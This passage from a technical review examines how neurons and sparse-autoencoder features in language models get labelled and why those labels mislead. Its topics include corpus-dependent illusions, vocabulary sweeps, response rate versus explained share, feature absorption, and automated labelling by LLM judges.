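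Pooling the corpora can still hide one of a neuron's themes from the rater. When the researchers compared the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, one corpus's top ten activations were all higher than the other's, so the top ten sentences from the pooled text would all come from that corpus. Reading the top examples from each corpus separately avoids this, and the paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

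The second explanation, for why the top examples have a theme at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings. If one question about a song has an extreme value on neuron 221, other questions about songs will have high values too, and they fill the top ten. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a local concept. The sentences form a cluster, but the concept doesn't become steadily more common along any direction. A global concept has such a direction across all text, while a dataset-level concept has one only within a single corpus.

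They tested this by comparing the similarities between the top sentences and their nearest neighbours with the similarities among the top sentences themselves. If the top ten are a cluster of neighbours, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 when the annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come primarily from local clusters, but because the overlaps are so small, the test is stronger evidence that patterns and clusters are linked than that clusters explain most of the patterns.

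Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. A rater who labels many neurons from one corpus may keep seeing the same few odd sentences. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

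The third explanation is annotator error. Six people took part, and the number of patterns they recorded ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

Some neurons did have a stable relationship with particular words. The researchers sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. So global concepts exist in BERT, but they are easy to miss in the top ten sentences because a sentence usually involves several concepts and a neuron may also be related to several.

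### Do MLP neurons behave the same way?

Elhage and colleagues describe the BERT paper as a warning about the neurons in MLP layers, but the paper studied sentence embeddings, not MLP neurons. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested that the illusion occurs there too, but this also used sentence embeddings.

The result for random directions probably doesn't hold for MLP neurons. In BERT, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer goes mostly through linear operations. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the axes of such a space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs. The individual numbers are then no more meaningful than any other direction, which fits the result for random directions. In an MLP layer, the non-linear function gives us some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. MLP neurons are also often inactive,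 whereas every sentence gives some value on each of BERT's 768 numbers.

Even an ordinary polysemantic neuron would probably get different labels depending on the corpus. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that fires on citations and dialogue, among other things. A rater would probably label it "citations" if the corpus were scientific papers and "dialogue" if it were novels.

Elhage and colleagues say several factors reduce the risk of certain misunderstandings in their exploration of SoLU neurons, though they would not stand behind most of their theories with high confidence. One useful check in their paper does not rely on a corpus. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of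 mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. An unrepresentative corpus could explain why the neuron appeared to fire on base64, but it could not explain this pattern in the weights. This evidence is weaker in deeper models, because later layers also process what the neuron adds.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study of GPT-2 and a family of models called Pythia may avoid the illusion. They chose next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the embedding of one token. The score for neuron $i$ is

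$$s_i = \max_{t} \; w^{i}_{\text{out}} \cdot e^{t}$$

where $w^{i}_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights and $e^t$ is the embedding of token $t$. They expect a neuron that predicts "go" to do so in any kind of text. They also used 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a corpus that combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked, none came from only one source, and the average set drew on 4.3.

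That is better than the pooled BERT corpora would do, but it doesn't test the illusion, because Neo and colleagues did not compare labels from different corpora. They also selected the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, so the argument doesn't cover typical neurons. The token the neuron predicts stays constant, but a rater who looked for a theme in the preceding text could still find a different one in each corpus. For example, their "number" neuron is active both before "number one" in music charts and in phrases like "passport number". Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

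Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on the MLP neurons of a current language model. The nearest recent evidence concerns SAE features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) used one dataset to select features that detect whether a question is answerable, then tested them on other datasets. Some still worked well, but performance varied greatly between datasets. Combining more features improved results on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on the new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and Chen, 2024) similarly found that a simplified version of a model matched the original on its training data but not on other kinds of input.

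### Feeding every token to the model

A vocabulary sweep avoids the problem of rare tokens by not using a corpus. The researcher gives the model each token in the vocabulary once, usually after a start-of-text marker, and records the neuron's activation. For GPT-2 this takes 50,257 inputs of two tokens each, or about 100,000 tokens. A corpus would need about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including a given token that occurs once per million.

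In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used sweeps to label SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has a much larger vocabulary. They tested 255,994 tokens. The usual alternative was a set of examples from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes the text on which features fire. Those examples came from 4.7 million tokens, about nine times as many as the sweep needed.

For one feature, the 45 corpus examples from the website consisted mostly of the English word "the". The sweep found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. These tokens included "InThe" and the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the". A rater who saw only the corpus examples might well have labelled the feature "the".

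The sweep also showed only part of the feature's behaviour. The word "the" was not among its 22 tokens, presumably because the feature responds to it only after a word like "in". The most specific label, Italian words of the "nel" type, leaves out the English text that dominated the corpus examples. It still got a perfect score on test prompts, so the prompts evidently did not test for that omission.

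Across 100 features, first labels based on a sweep scored 72.7 out of 100, while those based on the website's examples scored 82.1. The score combines how often the feature fires on text that fits the label with how often it does not fire on similar text that doesn't fit. After an AI agent refined the labels, the scores were 88.5 and 91.4. On average, sweeps were slightly worse evidence than ordinary text, even though they covered the whole vocabulary.

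Another of Liu and colleagues' features did not fire on any token in the first sweep. When they put "Despite" before each token and repeated the sweep, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature apparently responds to something good that the writer is about to set aside, which no single token can express.

The same is true of many neurons. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons in the early layers of SoLU models that fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. None of them fires on "die" in English or in the other two languages. A sweep of the vocabulary includes "die" only once, with no context to identify the language, so it can't reveal which language each neuron responds to. A corpus can, but only if it contains the right languages. If it had only German and English text, "the word *die* in German" and "the word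 *die* in any language except English" would fit the first neuron equally well.

Testing every possible input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer, because GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples. Researchers therefore have to choose a few contexts, as Liu and colleagues did with "Despite", and they already need some idea of what the neuron does to choose well.

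How much a sweep reveals depends on the kind of neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained copies of a model. The most common type fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word, and a sweep works well for this type. Other neurons depend on the previous token, such as one that fires when the previous token contains a comma. A sweep would find that neuron if the researcher varied the previous token instead of the current one. A third group responds to the kind of text, and many neurons in this group fire on anything that isn't English.

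Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studies how neurons respond to context from the model's weights. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer spread their attention widely and depend little on the content of the text. Gibson argues that the normalising term in these heads is stable for a given type of text, and estimates it from a single sample. The heads' combined output is then approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, so Gibson can work out how each token in the vocabulary would affect a neuron when it appears nearby, without finding text that contains it. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way, all in the first layer, where attention has mixed the tokens only once.

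### Counting tokens instead of reading them

For neurons that respond to specific tokens, a computer can replace the rater and check every occurrence in a large corpus. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive, and no threshold is necessary. With over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, Reddit, code and other text, they looked for token detectors in three steps:

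1. Select neurons for which between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. For each neuron, keep only the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the time.
3. Check that the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of firings.

These rules require both an explained share of firings and a response rate of at least 95%, which is much stricter than the SoLU rule. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", or "he", "him" and "himself". Together the detectors respond to over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

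The labels are reliable for the text that Voita and colleagues used, but they depend on that text. A token that occurs once per million tokens would appear in it only about five times. If the neuron fires all five times, its true response rate to that token could still be as low as 55%. The text was also mostly English and code, so a neuron that fires on "die" in English but not in German would probably pass as a detector of "die" in general.

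They also found that more than 80% of the detectors make the model less likely to output the tokens they detect. The detector for "title", for example, promotes "holder" and suppresses "title", so a label based on when it fires could easily mislead someone trying to predict its effect.

Other OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons respond to different sets of positions and together cover the whole text. A rater would find no theme in their firings. A sweep would be even less useful, because it puts every token in the same position, so such a neuron would fire on the whole vocabulary or on none of it.

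*TopK Language Models* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. Its measure, token entropy, is low when a few tokens account for most of a neuron's total activation and high when the total is spread over many:

$$p_d = \frac{\sum_{i:\,d_i = d} h(i)}{\sum_{i} h(i)}, \qquad H_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{d} p_d \log p_d$$

Here $h(i)$ is the activation at position $i$ in the corpus, $d_i$ is the token there, and $p_d$ is token $d$'s share of the total activation. Common tokens strongly influence this measure because they occur often. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on "the", which makes up 5% of the text, and on 1,000 rare tokens that each occur once per million. "The" then contributes 98% of the total, and the entropy is the same as for a neuron that responds equally to about 1.3 tokens. Averaging the activation over each token's occurrences first would correct this, although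 the averages for rare tokens would be unreliable.

Many neurons never fire on the text available. In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons did not fire once on over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons "dead", but acknowledge that they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. Even if a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, its trigger could plausibly occur as often as once in 6.7 million. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so such a pattern could have appeared in it about 27,000 times. Some of these neurons may therefore have a clear function, but nobody has yet found the text that would reveal it.

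## Leaving out cases where the neuron stays silent

A rater who reads only the passages in which a neuron fires can misjudge it, even if the corpus covers every kind of text, because those passages don't show how often the concept appears when the neuron doesn't fire.

### A neuron for "apple"

Take an invented neuron that fires on the word "apple" only when it is the first word of a sentence. A corpus of one million sentences contains the word 1,000 times, including 40 times at the start of a sentence, so the neuron fires 40 times. The rater reads 20 of these passages, finds "Apple" shaded in each one, and labels the neuron "apple". At least three labels fit every firing:

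| Label | Explained share of firings | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 100% | 4% |
| first word of a sentence | 100% | 0.004% |
| "apple" as the first word of a sentence | 100% | 100% |

Reading the other 20 passages or using a corpus a thousand times larger would not change the first column. An observant rater might notice that every shaded word starts a sentence, but the 80% rule doesn't require the rater to check.

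The passages do contain a little evidence about silence. Suppose each of the 40 also has one unshaded "apple" in the middle of a sentence. A rater who counted these would find 40 firings on 80 occurrences and estimate the response rate at 50%, when it is really 4%. The estimate is too high because every passage in the collection has at least one firing. If the collection includes every passage with a firing, then

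$$P(\text{firing} \mid \text{concept}) = P(\text{firing} \mid \text{concept, collected}) \times P(\text{collected} \mid \text{concept})$$

Here that is 50% × 8%, or 4%. The 8% is the share of occurrences that are in collected passages, 80 out of 1,000. The rater can work out the 50% from those passages, but the 8% depends on text outside the collection.

A computer can find text about "apple" with a word search, but a person has to read text to recognise that it concerns "law". If one snippet in a thousand concerns law, someone reading at the SoLU raters' pace would need 17 to 33 hours per neuron to find 20 of them.

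Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their raters would not have detected it if a neuron fired on only some cases of the supposed pattern. The raters saw no negative examples, meaning cases of the pattern on which the neuron doesn't fire, unless one happened to be in the same snippet as a firing.

The omission may also affect the comparison of the two designs, because SoLU makes strong neurons suppress weak ones. In a layer of four neurons, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.25 if the other three inputs are also 1, but only about 0.02 if two of them are 4 instead. A SoLU neuron could therefore miss its concept when other neurons have large inputs. If this is common, SoLU neurons may fire more cleanly partly because they miss more cases, and the raters' verdicts would reflect only the cleaner firing.

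### Testing GPT-4's labels on sentences that fit them

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested labels in both directions. GPT-4 had already written explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each explanation had a score, which was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and the activations GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. Only about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. The researchers drew 300 of these at random and built two sets of test sentences for each:

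1. **Sentences that fit the explanation.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers, such as shades for "color-related words", and wrote a sentence around each. The share on which the neuron fires estimates the response rate.
2. **Sentences on which the neuron fires.** The researchers searched a large corpus for these, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words that set off the neuron fitted the explanation. The share that fits estimates the explained share of firings.

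In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 judges explanations about spelling badly, so they used a program for those instead.

The response rate (the paper's "precision") averaged 0.64, and the explained share (its "recall") averaged 0.50. So on average, even the neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained were silent on about a third of the sentences that should have activated them. The response rate was 0.78 for explanations about the form of a word and 0.62 for the rest. The F1 score was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain real information.

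One neuron closely resembles the invented "apple" neuron. Its explanation was "days of the week", but the days it did not fire for were ones that did not follow the word "on". It also fired consistently for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". A rater shown only phrases like "on Thursday" would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

The two figures depend on how the test was designed. Any activation above zero counted as firing, which raises the response rate but lowers the explained share, because faint activity on unrelated text counts as an error. The 20 phrases were the first that GPT-3.5 produced, and typical examples of a concept may activate a neuron more reliably than unusual ones. The results come from an early labelling method on an old model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

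The study also explains how a label can get a high score from GPT-4 while missing so much. The score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". The error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction $q$ of excerpts do, the probability is

$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

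If $q$ is 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron stays silent for half of what the label describes. By contrast, about half of the first set of test sentences would contain "2001".

### Which measures penalise a label that is too broad

As the "pet" example showed, rating top examples can't detect a label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by treating the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. The share of top examples that fit the label is then the same as recall:

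$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the strong firings that fit the label, and $FN$ counts those that don't. Cases where the concept is present but the neuron stays silent are false positives, which do not appear in the formula.

The researchers then checked 18 measures with two tests, both of which take a label known to match the neuron and make it less accurate. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated ones.

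| Measure | Neurons whose score drops when half the labels go | Neurons whose score drops when the labels double |
|---|---|---|
| Explained share of firings | 98.7% | 0% |
| Response rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

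*Results for real neurons.*

The last three pass, as do cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The response rate fails when used alone because it gives high scores to labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the "pet" neuron.

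Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in one input in 10,000 and the neuron matches it perfectly. Giving the concept label to twice as many inputs lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.99%, because nearly all inputs still lack the label and leave the neuron silent. The F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67 and intersection over union from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is.

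The fourth row resembles GPT-4's scoring method, with half of its inputs from the top examples and half chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues say this sampling is why explanations with very high scores did badly in the 2023 test. They add that taking extra inputs from the top is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it.

The researchers repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories instead of random additions and got essentially the same results. Real labels don't go wrong by adding random inputs, so the random additions alone might not have reflected real mistakes. The researchers also describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

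To their knowledge, no study with human raters had used a measure that passes. Most had measured only the explained share, largely because it is cheap. As an affordable compromise, they suggest having people rate the top examples, estimating the response rate from generated text, and combining the two in an F1 score.

Some of the same researchers soon ran what Oikarinen and colleagues call the first crowdsourced study to use such a measure, the Mechanical Turk study that computed correlations from a corrected sample of images. It covered two image models, and no equivalent study seems to exist yet for neurons in a language model.

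### Is the label too broad, or does the unit have gaps?

A low response rate may mean that the label is broader than what the unit responds to, as with "apple", and a better label would fix that. It may also mean that the unit misses cases no sensible label would exclude. Two studies of SAE features help distinguish these two causes.

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (July 2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson examined features of Claude 3 Sonnet that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had highlighted. They had a newer Claude model rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each concept, they kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the feature was active anywhere in each one. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were silent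 on most of the snippets about their concepts. A passage on how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing, rated 10 for neuroscience, did not activate the brain science feature at all.

Other features sometimes fired where the labelled feature was silent. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain science feature did not. Turner and colleagues suggest that several features may represent a broad topic together, although they could not explain every clear instance this way. The labels for these features appear to have been too broad.

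Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

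With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 could be due to chance. A feature that responds to 80% of such texts would score 50% or less about 3% of the time, so if all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would score that low. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23, because the same feature would score 20% or less only about once in 13,000 tries.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. These features therefore seem to have gaps that a reader could not predict from the examples.

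Most features did well, with an average response rate of 85% to 87% in the million-feature SAEs and 92% to 94% in SAEs with about 65,000. This is compatible with the much worse results for Claude's features, because a feature can respond reliably to text that closely resembles its own examples and still miss most of a topic as broad as neuroscience. The averages may be too high, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened text. At the largest size, this excluded 79% of the features. Tian and colleagues suggest applying the method to neurons, which would require a threshold for counting a neuron as firing.

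### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause of such gaps in SAEs. The paper studies features that seem to detect a word's first letter, because a computer can check every word's spelling without a rater. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B appears to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

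Given a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", the model still names the first letter of "short" correctly. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on that answer. When the researchers removed only the part of this feature that points along the "starts with S" direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. They named this phenomenon feature absorption because the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

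The SAE's training objective explains why this happens. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always involves both, so the SAE has to rebuild $u + v$. It can do this in two ways:

$$1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both are exact, but training also penalises the sum of the activations, which is 2 for the first and about 1.41 for the second. The second has the lower penalty, and it requires the "starts with S" feature to stay silent on "short".

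Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only with another, present 25% of the time. The SAE's unit for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. Its explained share stayed perfect, but its response rate fell to 80%.

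They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer active features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main feature is completely silent and one other feature clearly takes over.

Negative examples would not always reveal such gaps. If there are only a few exceptions, a rater who checks 20 random words can easily miss them all, and has no reason to try "short" in particular.

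Ordinary MLP neurons have no such penalty in training, so they don't necessarily have these gaps. The token detectors in OPT rarely miss their tokens, but Voita and colleagues selected them for that. It is unknown how often typical neurons miss arbitrary cases of an otherwise good label.

Later researchers have made absorption a routine test for SAEs. The benchmark collection *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version that also works in a model's late layers. It measures how much of the first-letter direction each feature supplies, without switching features off. Two papers that propose new SAE designs, *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), still use the first-letter task, and the second extends the test to families of related concepts. Better designs have not clearly solved the wider problem. Tian and colleagues tested seven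 designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large SAEs, and found that response rates fell in all of them as the SAEs grew.

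## Labelling examples from the whole activation range, by people and by language models

A rater who reads examples that activate the neuron weakly, as well as those that activate it strongly, can notice when the two groups have different themes. The choice of how many examples to take from each activation level can still change the rater's verdict.

### Equal-width intervals and quantiles

With equal-width intervals, the researcher divides the range from zero to the neuron's maximum into equal steps and draws the same number of examples from each. With quantiles, they divide the firings into groups with equal numbers of firings, such as deciles, and draw the same number of examples from each.

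Most of a neuron's firings are usually weak, so the two methods produce very different samples. For example, if a hypothetical neuron fires a million times and a fraction $e^{-a}$ of those firings have an activation above $a$, its highest activation will be about $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$.

| | 11 equal-width intervals | 10 deciles |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the lowest group | 0 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
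| Firings in the lowest group | 72% | 10% |
| Activations in the highest group | 12.6 to 13.8 | 2.3 to 13.8 |
| Firings in the highest group | three or four | 100,000 |
| Examples from above half the maximum | about 49% | about 0.1% |

Intervals give the rater a good view of the strong firings, but the lowest interval contains 72% of the firings and gets no more space on the page than the others. Deciles give a fair sample of all firings but almost never show the strongest. With two examples per decile, the rater has a 2% chance of seeing a firing above half the maximum.

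Averaging the ratings over equal-width intervals can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a label fits 20% of the firings in the lowest interval, 60% in the next, and all of them in the other nine. The average over the intervals is 89%. To get the explained share of all firings, the researcher has to weight each interval's share $s_k$ by the fraction of firings $w_k$ that fall in it:

$$\text{explained share} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

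This comes to 35%, or 57% when weighted by total activation. The same ratings would pass the 80% rule easily or fail it clearly, so a study that uses intervals should also report how many firings each contains.

Intervals are also sensitive to outliers. If one unusually strong firing doubled this neuron's maximum, the lowest interval would be twice as wide and would contain 92% of the firings, while the deciles would hardly change. Because of this sensitivity, Zhang and Wang object to scoring methods that express activations as fixed steps of the maximum.

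### Anthropic's blinded rating in 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose equal-width intervals. They thought their group's earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their range. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated SAE features and neurons from a one-layer model without knowing which was which.

Jermyn formed a hypothesis about each unit from its whole range, which the researchers had divided into 11 intervals, and then scored individual intervals against it. The scoring had five parts:

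| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the next tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 and not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some of the promoted tokens don't fit.

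The median score was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for the neurons'. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The neurons' median is compatible with the SoLU experiment, in which about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, because a median of 0 requires only that about half the scores be 0.

This rubric improves on the 80% rule in two ways. A vague label such as "public affairs" scores lower on specificity, and the rater has to check the unit's effect on the output as well as the inputs on which it fires. But the rubric doesn't account for cases where the concept occurs and the unit does not fire.

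The work was slow, so the sample was only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or two or three per unit. Only one person rated them, and the three SoLU raters had differed by a factor of two on ordinary neurons. A strict or lenient rater could have moved both medians but is unlikely to have produced the 12-point gap between them. The blinding may have been imperfect, because Ye and colleagues later found that neurons can be recognisable from the spread of their activations.

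Examples from stronger activation intervals fitted the hypotheses better than examples from weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some features may point in slightly the wrong direction. A feature at a small angle to the ideal one would still fire strongly on the right text, but also weakly on text unrelated to the concept.

### Specificity ratings in 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a language model did most of the rating. The researchers took four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and drew roughly 1,000 activations of each. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well each example matched the feature's description:

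- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature
- **2:** it is only loosely related to that text, or it fits the context nearby
- **1:** it is related to the wider context, but only vaguely or not near the activating text
- **0:** it is irrelevant throughout

The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They then plotted how often each rating occurred at each level of activation, which avoids the problem of averaging over intervals. The strong activations all matched the descriptions well, and the match worsened as activation fell.

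*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several explanations for the decline. The model may use the size of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present. The feature may fire weakly on related ideas, as the bridge feature seems to do on other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the descriptions may be slightly wrong in ways that show only at low activations. A label can stay as it is if weak activations represent low confidence, but it needs rewriting if the description is wrong.

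The researchers picked four features with straightforward interpretations, so these are not typical. When they applied the scale to randomly chosen features and neurons, the features were significantly more specific. However, the unit had fired on every rated example, so the ratings give a graded version of the explained share. The researchers said the response rate was harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias.

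Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since automated most of the labelling, and some of the newest tests use no labels.

### Language models as labellers and judges

Automated labelling of this kind began in 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the source of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of new passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This improves on the two-minute verdict because it tests the label's predictions, but the test passages mix top examples with random text, which rarely lowers the score of a label that is too broad.

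Bricken and colleagues adapted the method for their features and neurons, using Claude 2 in place of GPT-4. Each explanation drew on 49 examples. Ten came from the top interval, 24 from the other intervals and five from random text. The remaining ten showed the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but in other contexts. For example, if a feature fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these would show "the" in other kinds of text. Claude then predicted activations for 60 new examples. Twenty of these also showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts, so an explanation as broad as "the" would score lower. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

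The test examples were still not a fair sample of text. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common that kind of example is. But a typical feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to random text, where a prediction of zero is almost always right. The corrected score favoured explanations of when the feature doesn't fire, and heavily penalised even a few false alarms. Many features then scored close to zero.

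Simulation also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. In **detection**, the judge model receives a label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the unit. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

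Fuzzing and detection can disagree in an informative way. Suppose a unit fires on "the" in legal text and its label is just "the". In Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing, the passages that don't activate the unit have random tokens marked. Few of those tokens will be "the", so the label scores well. In detection, the label doesn't help to identify the passages that activate the unit, because nearly every passage contains "the".

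Both tests use far more activating passages than ordinary text contains, which makes broad labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose a judge using a label picks out 90% of activating passages and wrongly picks 5% of the others. The judge's accuracy would be 92.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At a rate of 0.01%, a million ordinary passages would contain 100 that activate the unit, and the judge would pick 90 of these along with about 50,000 others. The unit would fire on only 0.2% of the passages the judge picked as fitting its label.

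The main attraction of this pipeline is its low cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with an open model, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods. The group also found that the models' explanations resembled those people write.

### What a model misses when it reads only top examples

Language models make the same mistake as people when they read only top examples. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the 40 examples from which a model wrote each label. Labels from top examples were often concise, specific and accurate for those examples, but they did not cover the rest of the unit's firings. Labels from randomly chosen firings covered more of the range but sometimes fit the strongest firings less well. Labels from examples across all ten deciles could be too broad to be useful. If a unit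 has no single theme, the sampling method only affects whether the label leaves out some of the themes or becomes vague enough to include them all.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used top examples to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each label, one model read 10 to 20 top examples at a time and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A second model, the simulator, predicted activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

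A rater who gets only one attempt at labelling a neuron may write down a much worse label than they might find with more attempts. For one neuron, five candidate labels scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst was about specific terms in technical or official documents, and the best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB".

Choi and colleagues also compared the automatic descriptions with human ones for 100 random neurons. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the one whose descriptions scored best, one of the study's authors, labelled all 100. This annotator saw the same pool of top examples as the model and could revise a description after seeing its score.

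| | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions tried per neuron | 3 on average | 25 |
| Score from the fine-tuned simulator | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Score from a general-purpose model | 0.34 | 0.38 |

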